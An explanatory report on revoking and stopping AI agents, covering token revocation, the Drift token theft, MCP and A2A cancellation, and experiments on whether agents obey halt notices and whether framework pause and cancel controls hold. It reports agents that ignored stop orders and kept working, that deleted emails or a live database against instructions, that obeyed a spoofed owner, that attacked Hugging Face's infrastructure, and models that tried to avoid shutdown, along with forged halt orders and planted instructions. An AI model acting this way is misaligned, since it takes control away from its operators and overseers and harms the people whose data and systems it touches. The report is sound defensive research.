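A large organisation may have many gateways, and each needs the new setting. Silverlock describes a procedure for narrowing an agent's permissions before it receives protected data. Each enforcement component clears its stored decisions and confirms that it has adopted the new rules. Open network connections must close or be reauthorized. The agent gets the data only after every component has confirmed. A clinic could use the same confirmations when revoking a permission, but it would have no data to withhold while it waited for them. A missing confirmation would mean only that one gateway might still be forwarding requests.

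### Counting the calls

The number of calls an agent can still make after the decision is at most

N = r × W

where r is the number of calls per second and W is the exposure window in seconds. At two calls a second, the routes compare as follows:

| Route | Longest window | Further calls | Routine cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, checked offline | 1 hour | 7,200 | 1 renewal |
| Five-minute token, checked offline | 5 minutes | 600 | 12 renewals |
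| Issuer's answer, stored for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 | 120 queries |
| Issuer asked at every call | About one round trip | 1 at most | 7,200 queries |
| Notice that arrives in 2 seconds | 2 seconds | About 4 | No queries; one message per event |
| Gateway with a switch | Time to turn the switch | Only those already forwarded | 7,200 forwarded calls |

The table has no row for revocation at the issuer because its effect depends on how the service checks tokens. A service that checks a one-hour token offline can accept up to 7,200 more calls after revocation, while one that reuses the issuer's answer for 30 seconds can accept up to 60. As with checks on a timer, the average delay is half the maximum, so a service that checks one-hour tokens offline typically accepts 3,600 calls after revocation.

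A thousand agents with 30-second answers generate 120,000 queries an hour even when no permission changes. Notices avoid these queries but can get lost. Suppose one notice in a hundred does, and the token then works until it expires. With one-hour tokens, the average number of further calls is

0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 3,600 ≈ 40

It would be about 7 with five-minute tokens and about 1,000 with 28-hour tokens, so a service that relies on notices still benefits from short-lived tokens.

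### When the issuer is unreachable

If the issuer goes down, a service that checks tokens offline continues to accept them until they expire, and then nobody can renew them. A 20-minute outage would interrupt about a third of agents with one-hour tokens and all agents with five-minute tokens. The clinic's revocation request also can't reach the issuer, so the clinic has to keep retrying and meanwhile stop the agent another way, such as with its own gateway.

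A service that normally asks the issuer has a harder choice, and Richer's standard doesn't settle it. If the distributor's server refuses every token it can't check, the clinic can't buy gloves during the outage. If the server relies on the last answer it received, an attacker who blocks its connection to the issuer can keep a revoked token working. The server could apply different rules to different actions, for example by accepting an answer a few minutes old for requests to read stock but refusing new orders.

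Failures are harder to detect with notices. A service that receives none can't tell whether nothing has changed or the connection is broken, unless the issuer also sends test messages at regular intervals. A broken gateway is safe because it forwards nothing. Silverlock calls for the system that distributes an agent's permissions to the enforcement points to also block access when it fails.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

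All these windows start when someone decides to withdraw a permission. In August 2025, that decision came after thieves had taken what they wanted.

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let these companies connect it to other software, especially Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens.

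Thieves misused the Salesforce tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

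One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare (2025), the thieves first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August at 22:14 UTC. They spent parts of the next few days studying how it organised its support cases and how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August at 11:11 they started a bulk export, and just over three minutes later they had the text of the cases. They then deleted the job to hide the export. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

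On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse and three days after the export from Cloudflare, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that it gave no indication that the tokens had been stolen. Customers who followed the advice gave Drift new tokens before Mandiant began its investigation. On 23 August, Cloudflare learned that the theft affected it. Workday, a business software company, learned of the problem the same day, then disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens itself.

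The revocation of 20 August covered only the Salesforce connection. On 9 August, the thieves also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google reported on 28 August, 19 days later, that it had revoked those tokens. Earlier that day, at 04:09 UTC, Salesforce had disabled Drift's connection altogether, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), and it later disabled all other Salesloft connections as a precaution. It restored the other connections on 7 September but left Drift's disabled.

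Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but each customer had to revoke its own API keys at the service that had issued them. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

Faster revocation would have made little difference for Cloudflare, since even a two-second notice on 20 August would have come three days after the export. Shorter-lived access tokens would probably not have helped much either, because the thieves also had refresh tokens. Counting calls also has limits, as a single job took the whole set of cases.

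Restricting the tokens to certain network addresses might have stopped the thieves even if nobody had noticed them. Salesloft said that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known list of addresses, and the logins Cloudflare recorded came from rented servers that Salesloft lists as malicious. A Salesforce customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have refused those logins. However, the thieves had already entered Drift's systems and might still have got through by sending their requests from there.

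### Keys and identities in newer standards

A token can also be tied to a secret key, so that a thief who has only the token can't use it. Silverlock recommends doing this with DPoP, an existing OAuth standard in which the client signs a proof for each request with its key. In the Drift case, DPoP would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

Silverlock singles out AAuth among the drafts for agent identity. AAuth's ninth draft would give each running instance of an agent its own identity. If the clinic had three purchasing agents and one began to follow planted instructions, the distributor could refuse that one and continue to serve the other two. If all three shared a token, the distributor would have to cut off all of them or none.

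## Ordering a running agent to stop

After the clinic revokes its purchasing agent's permission to order from the distributor, the agent keeps running. It may order from another supplier or send clinic data to the distributor's sales agent in a message. To prevent that, someone has to stop the agent itself.

A cooperative stop, such as the buyer typing "stop" into the chat window, works only if the agent obeys it. An enforced stop comes from a component the agent doesn't control. For example, the clinic's host can shut down the program that runs the agent.

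### Who may give the order

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) contrasts agents with escalators. Anyone may press an escalator's red button, because a trapped person is easy to see and stopping the steps is generally safe. Harm done by an agent is harder to see, and stopping the agent partway through a task can also cause harm. Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what the arrangement can interrupt, who may order the interruption, what evidence justifies the order, and whose judgement of that evidence counts.

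In the glove order, several parties might want to stop the purchasing agent, but each can do only part of it alone.

| Who wants it to stop | What that party can do alone | What depends on someone else |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, as the user | Press a stop button, if the host has one that ends the program | Anything typed to the agent, which the agent has to obey |
| The clinic's IT staff, as the operator | End the program; switch off its gateway | Stopping work the agent has handed to the freight agent |
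| The distributor, as the counterparty | Refuse the agent's requests | Halting the agent |
| A court or regulator | Order the clinic to stop the agent, and penalise it for refusing | Halting the agent |

A counterparty can shut out an agent it has no authority over. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could defend its systems but didn't know whom to ask to halt the agents.

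A court or regulator gives its order to a company, whose staff must carry it out with the controls they have. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had cited a method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter against that method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

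The law gives little guidance on these questions. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and in some circumstances the organisation using the system must suspend it. Perez points out that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may resume. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping.

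The clinic and the distributor therefore have to settle these questions themselves. They might let any buyer or member of the clinic's IT staff halt the purchasing agent, let the distributor request a halt, and let only the IT staff restart the agent.

### Checking who sent the order

Anyone can halt an agent that obeys every stop order. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges.

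A rival wholesaler might be able to stop the purchasing agent without contacting it, by planting a false notice of the clinic's cancellation on a web page. The language model has only the text to judge by, so the software that receives a stop order should verify the sender before passing the order to the model.

In A2A, the server checks credentials for cancellations as it does for other requests. A2A Protocol requires the server to return an error if the caller lacks permission. The server also must not reveal that a task exists to a caller who isn't allowed to access it, which makes it harder for strangers to find tasks to cancel. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its agent service, requires a caller to have a suitable OAuth scope to cancel a task.

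Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* documents another A2A implementation, in which the display-name trick does not work. The server takes the user's identity from the verified credentials, and a user name sent in a separate header cannot override it.

The clinic can accept stop orders from many people, as long as an order only halts the agent. If someone halts the purchasing agent by mistake, the clinic loses some time and can restart it, whereas an agent that follows planted instructions may keep spending. In the display-name case, even a genuine order to stop should not have authorised the agent to delete files or transfer privileges.

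### Stopping an agent from outside the conversation

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 42 incidents, people recognised a problem but failed to regain control by stopping the agent, overriding it or getting a person to take over. Seventeen of these involved agents working with high autonomy.

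One such agent belonged to a director at Meta who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The agent, which ran on the open-source agent program OpenClaw, began deleting emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she ended the program from her computer. By then, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

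Wang and colleagues found that users who regained control usually did so from outside the interaction, for example through a second device or an administrator. In Germany, a smart speaker began playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while its owner was away, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it.

Typing a prohibition in advance has the same weakness as typing "stop", because the agent weighs it against its other instructions. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted another company's live database even though that company's founder had told it to make no changes.

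In another 60 incidents, the problem was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. For example, a coding agent deleted a company's database and all its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a stop button to help much. Requiring approval before the deletion might have helped.

These counts don't show how often stops fail, since incident databases are unlikely to record stops that worked. Perez used two language models to classify incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but didn't, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means rather than of legal authority. Perez's incidents come from the AI Incident Database, one of Wang and colleagues' two sources, so the studies are not fully independent.

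### Cancelling work in MCP

A program usually asks another to stop by sending a cancellation. Suppose the purchasing agent has requested a stock search from the distributor's server, and the buyer presses "cancel". Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client connected over the web closes the stream it is waiting on for the answer, and the server must treat this as a cancellation. If the server is a program on the same machine, the client sends a message with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason.

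The server should then stop the work, free the resources and send no response. But it may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished, or can't cancel that kind of work. The client receives no confirmation either way. The server must also treat an accidental disconnection as a cancellation, so a clinic computer that loses its network connection may cancel its own search.

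The previous version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), described in *Cancellation* (2025), let either side send a cancellation. In the current version, a server may send one only to close a stream of updates that a client has subscribed to. If the distributor wants the purchasing agent to stop, its server can refuse the agent's requests, but MCP has no message it can send to halt the agent.

For longer jobs, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets a server answer a tool call with a task identifier and continue the work in the background. The ordinary cancellation notice doesn't apply to such a task, so the client has to send a separate cancel request.

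The server must acknowledge that request but doesn't have to stop the work. The task may still be listed as "working" afterwards and may end as "completed". The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the request, but if it deletes the task's identifier too, the clinic can't check whether the work stopped.

A cancellation can also fail because the client never sends it. A user's bug report, *Cursor doesn't send MCP cancellation notifications when user clicks cancel button*, describes this fault in an October 2025 version of Cursor, an AI code editor. The tools kept running until they finished or timed out. Later versions may have fixed this.

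### Cancelling work in A2A

A2A likewise guarantees only that the server will try to cancel a task. According to A2A Protocol, the server returns the task with its updated state, or an error if it can't cancel or find the task.

A client that is unsure whether a cancellation arrived can send it again without further effect. But if the server has already cancelled the task and deleted its record, it may return "task not found". The server returns the same error for a task that never existed or that the client isn't allowed to access, so the client can't treat the error as proof that the work stopped.

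A lack of updates also doesn't prove that an agent has stopped. Google Cloud tells clients to expect no further updates after a cancellation, if the agent supports cancelling, but a freight agent could stop sending updates and keep looking for a van.

| | MCP request | MCP task | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the client cancels | Closes the stream or sends a notice | Sends a cancel request | Sends a cancel request |
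| What the server has to do | Treat a closed stream as a cancellation | Acknowledge the request | Attempt to cancel |
| What the client learns | Nothing | That the server accepted the request | The task's state, as the server reports it |

In both protocols, cancellation is a request, partly because of timing. The server may have already sent its finished answer when the cancellation arrives, and an action may take effect after the client has cancelled. Some work also can't be stopped halfway. The distributor's server can easily abandon a stock search, but it may not be able to recall an order from the warehouse.

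Even if the protocols required servers to stop every cancelled task, the clinic would have only the distributor's word that its server had complied.

### Asking an agent to stay out

These cancellations come from the client that requested the work. A service may also want to turn away an agent that somebody else sent, or ask it to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard notice for this, the Recuse Signal, and tests whether agents obey it. The notice arrives over the connection the agent is using, whereas a permission manifest is a separate file that the agent reads.

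The notice begins with a line in a fixed format that software can recognise, followed by an explanation in ordinary language. The line contains one of four directives to the agent: "deny" (a request to leave), "throttle" (a request to slow down), "warn" (advice), or "halt" (a request to stop work already under way).

Munirathinam built versions for three kinds of system but tested agents' obedience only over SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer and run commands there. In the first experiment, agents had to check how much disk space was free on a server. They had valid credentials and the task was harmless, so the notice was their only reason to leave.

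Without a "deny" notice from the server, the agents completed the task. With the notice, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each withdrew in all five trials, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, withdrew in both of its trials. Munirathinam then told the agents in their standing instructions that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, while the other two agents still withdrew every time. Claude Code treated the server's notice as more authoritative than the claim in its instructions.

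Either response could be right. If the authorisation was genuine, GPT-4o did what the owner wanted, but if someone had invented it, withdrawing would have protected the server. The agents had no way to verify whether it was genuine.

A larger experiment tested five models, with 20 trials for each directive. Four of them usually withdrew after a "deny" notice:

| Model | Withdrew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 |
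| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Total | 66 of 80 |

The total is 82.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 90%. Munirathinam left out the fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, because it mostly produced garbled output and never connected. It registered the notice in only three trials and went ahead in all three.

The models did distinguish between directives. None withdrew in the 176 trials where they saw a "throttle" or "warn" notice. But "throttle" didn't measurably reduce the number of commands they ran, and no agent told its user about a "warn" notice in 100 trials.

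A "deny" notice could keep out many agents that arrived by mistake, but the distributor would still need to refuse the rest. The notice also works only if the agent's software passes it to the model. For example, SSH software may not display a login notice when an agent sends a single command without opening an interactive session.

### Asking an agent to halt midway

In the next experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. Munirathinam inserted a "halt" notice after the first or second command. The same text appeared at the end of the command's output in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

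| Where the halt appeared | Agent stopped | Agent mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

After the halt, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the check. They finished the check in all 20 trials without a halt.

According to Munirathinam, whether an agent notices a halt depends on where it appears. A model reads command output for the figures it needs and skips the rest, but it reads a message in the conversation as an instruction. Even an agent that notices the halt still has a task to finish, and the agents tended to run their remaining commands, write the summary and only then mention that someone had asked them to stop. An agent that withdraws at the start has no unfinished work to abandon. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it as the cause,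 because the notices and tasks also differed.

The test counted an agent as stopped only if it ran no further commands, so an agent that finished two harmless checks and then reported the halt got the same result as one that ignored the halt completely.

A model can also have good reason to ignore an order to halt that appears in a tool's output. Developers want models to resist instructions planted in such output, and an unverified halt order looks much like one. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use the signal to manipulate an agent. For models to obey these orders safely, developers would need software that first checks where each one came from.

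When the halt order appeared in the command output after the second command, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and mentioned the halt in 19. GPT-4o mini again stopped in none of 20. Gemini completed the check in all of the ten trials with no halt order, so it wasn't simply finishing early.

Munirathinam concludes that requests to stop are less effective midway through a run than at the start. That holds for the two OpenAI models, but Gemini obeyed 80% of the time midway and only 55% at the start. With 20 trials in each case, Gemini's difference could be due to chance, but its results don't support the general conclusion.

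### Stopping the loop

In the last experiment, Munirathinam placed an interceptor in the agent's loop, where each tool's result goes back to the model. The interceptor searched each result for the "halt" line and ended the loop as soon as it found one.

The trials covered six models using simulated tools. Each model had 20 trials with the interceptor, 20 with only the notice, and ten with neither. The interceptor stopped the agent in all 120 of its trials. With only the notice, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%), and 20 of those were with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the other five models stopped in at most five of its 20 trials. Agents carried out 195 further actions after receiving the notice alone, and none after the interceptor had detected the notice.

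The interceptor achieved a perfect result because it is ordinary code that ends the loop whenever the line appears, and the model never gets another turn to decide whether to continue. The trials show that this code worked with six models' ways of calling tools, including several calls at once, but not that the models became more obedient.

If the clinic installed such an interceptor, the distributor's server could halt the clinic's purchasing agent, which it can't do through MCP's cancellation message. But the interceptor receives the order to halt only when a tool returns a result. If the agent is waiting ten minutes for an answer from the freight agent, the halt may be delayed until the answer arrives, so the clinic's staff also need a way to end the loop directly.

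The interceptor also recognises a halt by its wording and doesn't verify the sender. A dishonest seller could put that wording in a product description and halt any agent whose interceptor reads it. The interceptor caused no false stops in 60 trials, but those trials contained only harmless tool output. The clinic could guard against forgery by accepting only halts with a valid signature from a party it has authorised to send them.

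These samples are small, so GPT-4o mini's 0 out of 20, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may respond differently. The newest, Claude Sonnet 5, was tested only with simulated tools, where it was among the five models that rarely stopped without the interceptor.

### When the user changes the request

Users often want to interrupt an agent without stopping the whole job. InterruptBench (Henry Peng Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long website tasks during which the user adds to, revises or withdraws a request. According to Munirathinam's summary of the results, handling these interruptions is still difficult even for strong models.

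In the glove order, the buyer might add a box of masks, switch from nitrile gloves to vinyl, and then decide against the masks. An interceptor that ends the loop would not help here, because the clinic still wants the gloves. The model has to work out which of its remaining steps still apply. The clinic can narrow the agent's permissions so that an order for masks fails even if the model misunderstood the change.

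### Combining a request with an enforced stop

Perez points out that conventional software carries out a model's calls, so an operator can stop them by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. In controlled tests, some models have tried to avoid being shut down, which is another reason to keep these controls out of the agent's reach.

A request to stop is still useful alongside an enforced stop. An agent that obeys can report what it has finished and left undone. The identifier in a Recuse notice also lets the clinic record who asked which agent to stop, and when.

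However, an agent that is only asked to stop may keep acting. The clinic can prevent this by having its host block all tool calls immediately while letting the model write a final report. If the clinic suspects that the agent has been following planted instructions, it should check that report against the host's own log of calls.

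## Whether pause, cancel and timeout controls hold back actions

Most developers build on an agent framework, a software library that supplies the agent's loop and controls for stopping the agent: a pause for human approval, a way to cancel a run, and a time limit. If the clinic's host relies on these controls, it can stop the agent only as reliably as they do.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the controls of six open-source frameworks. All six let through actions that a user would expect the controls to hold back. The main tests used no model, so these failures were not caused by a model disobeying an order to stop.

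### Four expectations

Khan starts from four things an operator expects:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its protected actions happens.
2. A rejected action never happens.
3. Resuming a run doesn't repeat an action it has already completed.
4. Once the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

An action counts as having happened when it reaches its commit point. A tool may keep preparing a payment after a cancellation without breaking the fourth expectation, as long as it never sends the payment.

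No framework formally promises all this. Khan infers the expectations from the controls' names and documentation. For example, according to LangGraph's documentation, its approval feature lets a developer "pause graph execution at specific points", which suggests that the whole workflow stops, not just one branch. The first expectation is the most open to dispute. A developer who requires approval for an order may want everything else to continue, but in the tests any outside action that runs while an approval is pending counts as a failure.

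Each test is a tiny workflow of ordinary functions in which an "action" adds a line to a log, which records when the action happened and how many times. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

### An action during the pause

Suppose the purchasing agent decides to order gloves and book a van in the same step. The clinic requires the buyer's approval for the order but not for the van.

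| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The framework starts two branches, one for the order and one for the van |
| 0.1 seconds | The order branch stops to ask for approval |
| 0.3 seconds | The van branch books the van |
| 0.4 seconds | The framework passes the approval request to the buyer |
| 40 seconds | The buyer rejects the order |

The clinic now has a van but no cargo for it. A faster decision would not have prevented this, because the van branch finished before the buyer received the request. In one demonstration, Khan used a tool that sent a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the test program's automatic rejection.

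This failure occurred in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. They organise parallel work in four different ways, so a single programming mistake is an unlikely cause. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks a person for feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause that could fail and no way for that feedback to prevent the action.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph to see which actions the controls failed to hold back. Each workflow was a branching tree of three to eight steps, with one approval and up to three actions.

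| Position of the action | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| Another branch, same round as the approval | 577 of 577 |
| Another branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The pattern arises because LangGraph runs steps in rounds. It starts every step that is ready, waits for them all to finish or pause, and then works out the next round. An approval request prevents the next round from starting but doesn't stop other steps in the current one.

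A developer can therefore protect the van booking by making it depend on the buyer's approval. Moving the booking to a later round of its own branch gives weaker protection, because it would wait for the buyer's answer but could go ahead even if the buyer said no. Nothing in that branch depends on the answer.

### Work repeated on resume

Now suppose that a single step pays the distributor a $50 deposit and then asks the buyer to approve the full order.

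| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 | The step pays the deposit and asks for approval |
| 9 | The buyer approves |
| 9 | LangGraph restarts the step from its beginning and pays the deposit again |
| 9 | The step reaches the approval, finds the buyer's answer and places the order |

LangGraph saves the workflow's state but not the exact line a step had reached. Its Python and JavaScript (LangGraph.js) versions both repeated the action in Khan's tests. Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid repeating the action by storing completed results with the data they need to resume. LlamaIndex Workflows restores its saved progress and didn't repeat the action either.

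In LangGraph, the clinic can avoid the second deposit by putting the payment in a separate step. In the random workflows, where actions had their own steps, LangGraph ran each completed action exactly once. But Khan reported that LangGraph may repeat a completed step if the computer crashes while saving its progress, and several other developers reproduced the fault.

### Actions after a cancellation or timeout

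The last kind of failure occurs when a tool is already running.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The payment tool starts work |
| 2 seconds | The clinic cancels the run, and the framework reports the cancellation |
| 5 seconds | The payment tool captures the money |

Whether this happens in Python depends on how the developer wrote the tool. An asynchronous tool gives up control whenever it waits for something, such as a network reply, and the framework can end it at that point. A blocking tool runs on a separate worker thread, which continues even if the framework stops waiting for it. In all five Python frameworks, actions on a worker thread took effect after the cancellation. Khan also tested asynchronous tools in three of these frameworks, and all three stopped them cleanly.

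LangGraph.js failed to stop even asynchronous tools, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt a promise, the object it normally uses to represent an unfinished operation. So a clinic that switches to a different payment library could lose the ability to cancel payments, even though its stop button looks the same.

A timeout can fail in the same way as the clinic's cancellation, but the frameworks differ more in how they handle timeouts. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the tool has finished, so the caller waits past the deadline and the action happens anyway. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not accept a time limit on a blocking tool. This is inconvenient, but the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

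| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Blocking tools only | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, with blocking tools; others not tested | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Blocking tools only | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Blocking tools only | No |
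| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval beforehand | Not tested | Yes | No, but the action happens before the late report |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Khan had to set the deadline for LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework from outside because neither had a time limit for a whole run. The clean results show that frameworks can avoid repeated work and late actions after a timeout. However, no tested framework holds back a parallel action during a pause or stops a blocking tool after a cancellation.

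### How often models trigger the pause failure

The pause failure occurs only if an agent's model requests the action that needs approval together with another call. Khan measured how often this happens by having each model attempt ten tasks 100 times each. In every task, the model had one consequential tool, such as a refund or a transfer, and two harmless lookup tools. The shares below count only runs in which the model called the consequential tool.

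| Model | Requested a lookup at the same time | Same, on the model's worst task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4-flash | 0% | 0% |

The service used to access a model can distort these figures. Through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, Llama and versions of Gemini and DeepSeek almost never combined calls, even when all the calls were harmless. The table therefore uses Khan's later tests of these three model families through other services. The Llama figure also leaves out 117 runs in which the model made up tools.

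Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each model 300 times across three of the tasks that tended to produce combined calls. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect while approval was pending. This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek, which never combined the calls. Whenever a model did combine them, the action went through. GPT-4o's results were similar in LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

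These numbers probably overstate the danger for an agent whose approvals are attached directly to its tools. In the models' plans, the calls beside the consequential one were harmless lookups. But Khan's LangGraph workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so when combined calls triggered the workflow, the action went through. If the approval had been directly in front of the action, only the lookups would probably have gone ahead.

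A plan with two consequential actions, such as the glove order and the van, is more worrying. Khan looked for such plans in τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service written by other researchers. In 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Of the 71 turns that included a consequential action, none also included a lookup. Nine combined two or more consequential actions, and GPT-4o produced all nine.

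Khan therefore calls the gap latent on ordinary tasks. The frameworks don't prevent the failure, but the models' usual behavior mostly keeps it from occurring. That behavior depends on the task. On five tasks Khan wrote that each needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, 60 of 165 reference solutions need at least two consequential actions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often.

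Khan found 13 public user reports of related failures, of which six concerned repeated work, five parallel approvals and two cancellation. None described an action that went ahead while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. Operators may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, so the absence of such reports is only weak evidence that it is rare.

### What the Temporal workflow engine fixes

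Temporal is a workflow engine, software that runs long business processes and records each completed step so that they can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same kinds of test on it because moving an agent to such an engine might seem an obvious remedy.

Temporal does avoid repeating completed work. While a workflow was paused for approval, Khan shut down the program running it and had a new one replay the workflow's whole history. Temporal returned the completed action's recorded result instead of running the action again.

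The other failures remained. A parallel action went ahead during the pause, though Temporal's documentation gives no indication that it would wait. A blocking tool receives a cancellation only if it sends heartbeats, which are regular signals that it is still working. A tool without heartbeats still carried out its action after the caller had received the cancellation, but the same tool stopped in time when it sent them. A tool that overran its time limit also completed its action after Temporal had reported the timeout.

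Moving the clinic's agent to Temporal would prevent the second deposit, but the agent would still book the van. The clinic would also have to rework how the agent's steps fit together.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options when one branch needs approval. It can make every other action in the step wait, which loses much of the benefit of running in parallel. It can let those actions go ahead. Or it can have each action wait for permission from a component that the framework's scheduler doesn't control.

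SoundGate, Khan's proposed repair, takes the third option. It is a small program that runs separately from the framework. Each tool gets a wrapper, a few lines of code that contact the gate just before the tool acts. The wrapper sends an identifier for the run, a key that names the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then works through these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
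2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A tool can act only after a gate releases the action. A fence rule makes the gate reject every later action from a cancelled run. A worker thread can still prepare a payment after the cancellation, but the gate blocks the tool from capturing the money.

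The second rule works only if a restarted step produces the same key as the original. If the key for the deposit comes from the order number, the keys match and the gate refuses the second deposit. If the tool generates a new key each time, the gate treats the second deposit as a new action.

In SoundGate, an approval pause holds only the actions marked as needing approval. It would hold the van booking only if the clinic had marked bookings too, and the buyer would then have to reject both the van and the order. Harmless lookups can continue during the pause, but the clinic has to decide in advance which actions need approval.

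When every action had to go through SoundGate, it let none through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. It also blocked all the other failures found in the six frameworks. The Python wrapper is 22 lines long, but finding every tool that needs it will probably take more work than writing it.

### How far the checks go

Khan checked the gate's rules with several formal methods. One program explored all 74.8 million states that a small model of the gate can reach and found no violation. A mathematical proof extended the result to any number of runs and actions. Another tool checked the gate's actual code for errors that occur when two requests arrive together.

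Testing and model checking also exposed two bugs during development, including one that could have released the same action twice. Khan fixed both.

The proofs apply to a model of the gate, not to the program itself. Khan ran 12 million random operations through both and found no difference. This is strong evidence that the program follows the model, but the tests could have missed a rare difference.

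### Cost and failure

To measure the gate's overhead, Khan ran 20 retail conversations from τ-bench with the gate and 20 without it. The gate approved each write automatically and didn't block any of the 20 legitimate ones. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write and at most 3.3 milliseconds, in conversations that typically lasted about 37 seconds. If the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase it, a typical reply takes 7 to 11 milliseconds.

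The wrapper has to refuse the agent's protected actions if the gate is unreachable, so a gate failure stops them. Khan also built a version that runs on three servers. In one test, it replaced a failed main server within 1.9 seconds and still refused an action that the old server had already released. An approval request that nobody answers stays on hold indefinitely unless the clinic adds a timer that rejects it.

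### Actions that bypass the gate

All these results assume that every action goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap the payment tool, the tool makes payments without the gate's approval, and the gate has no record of them. Khan provides a program that searches code for unwrapped calls, but it can miss calls inside third-party libraries or calls that the code builds while running.

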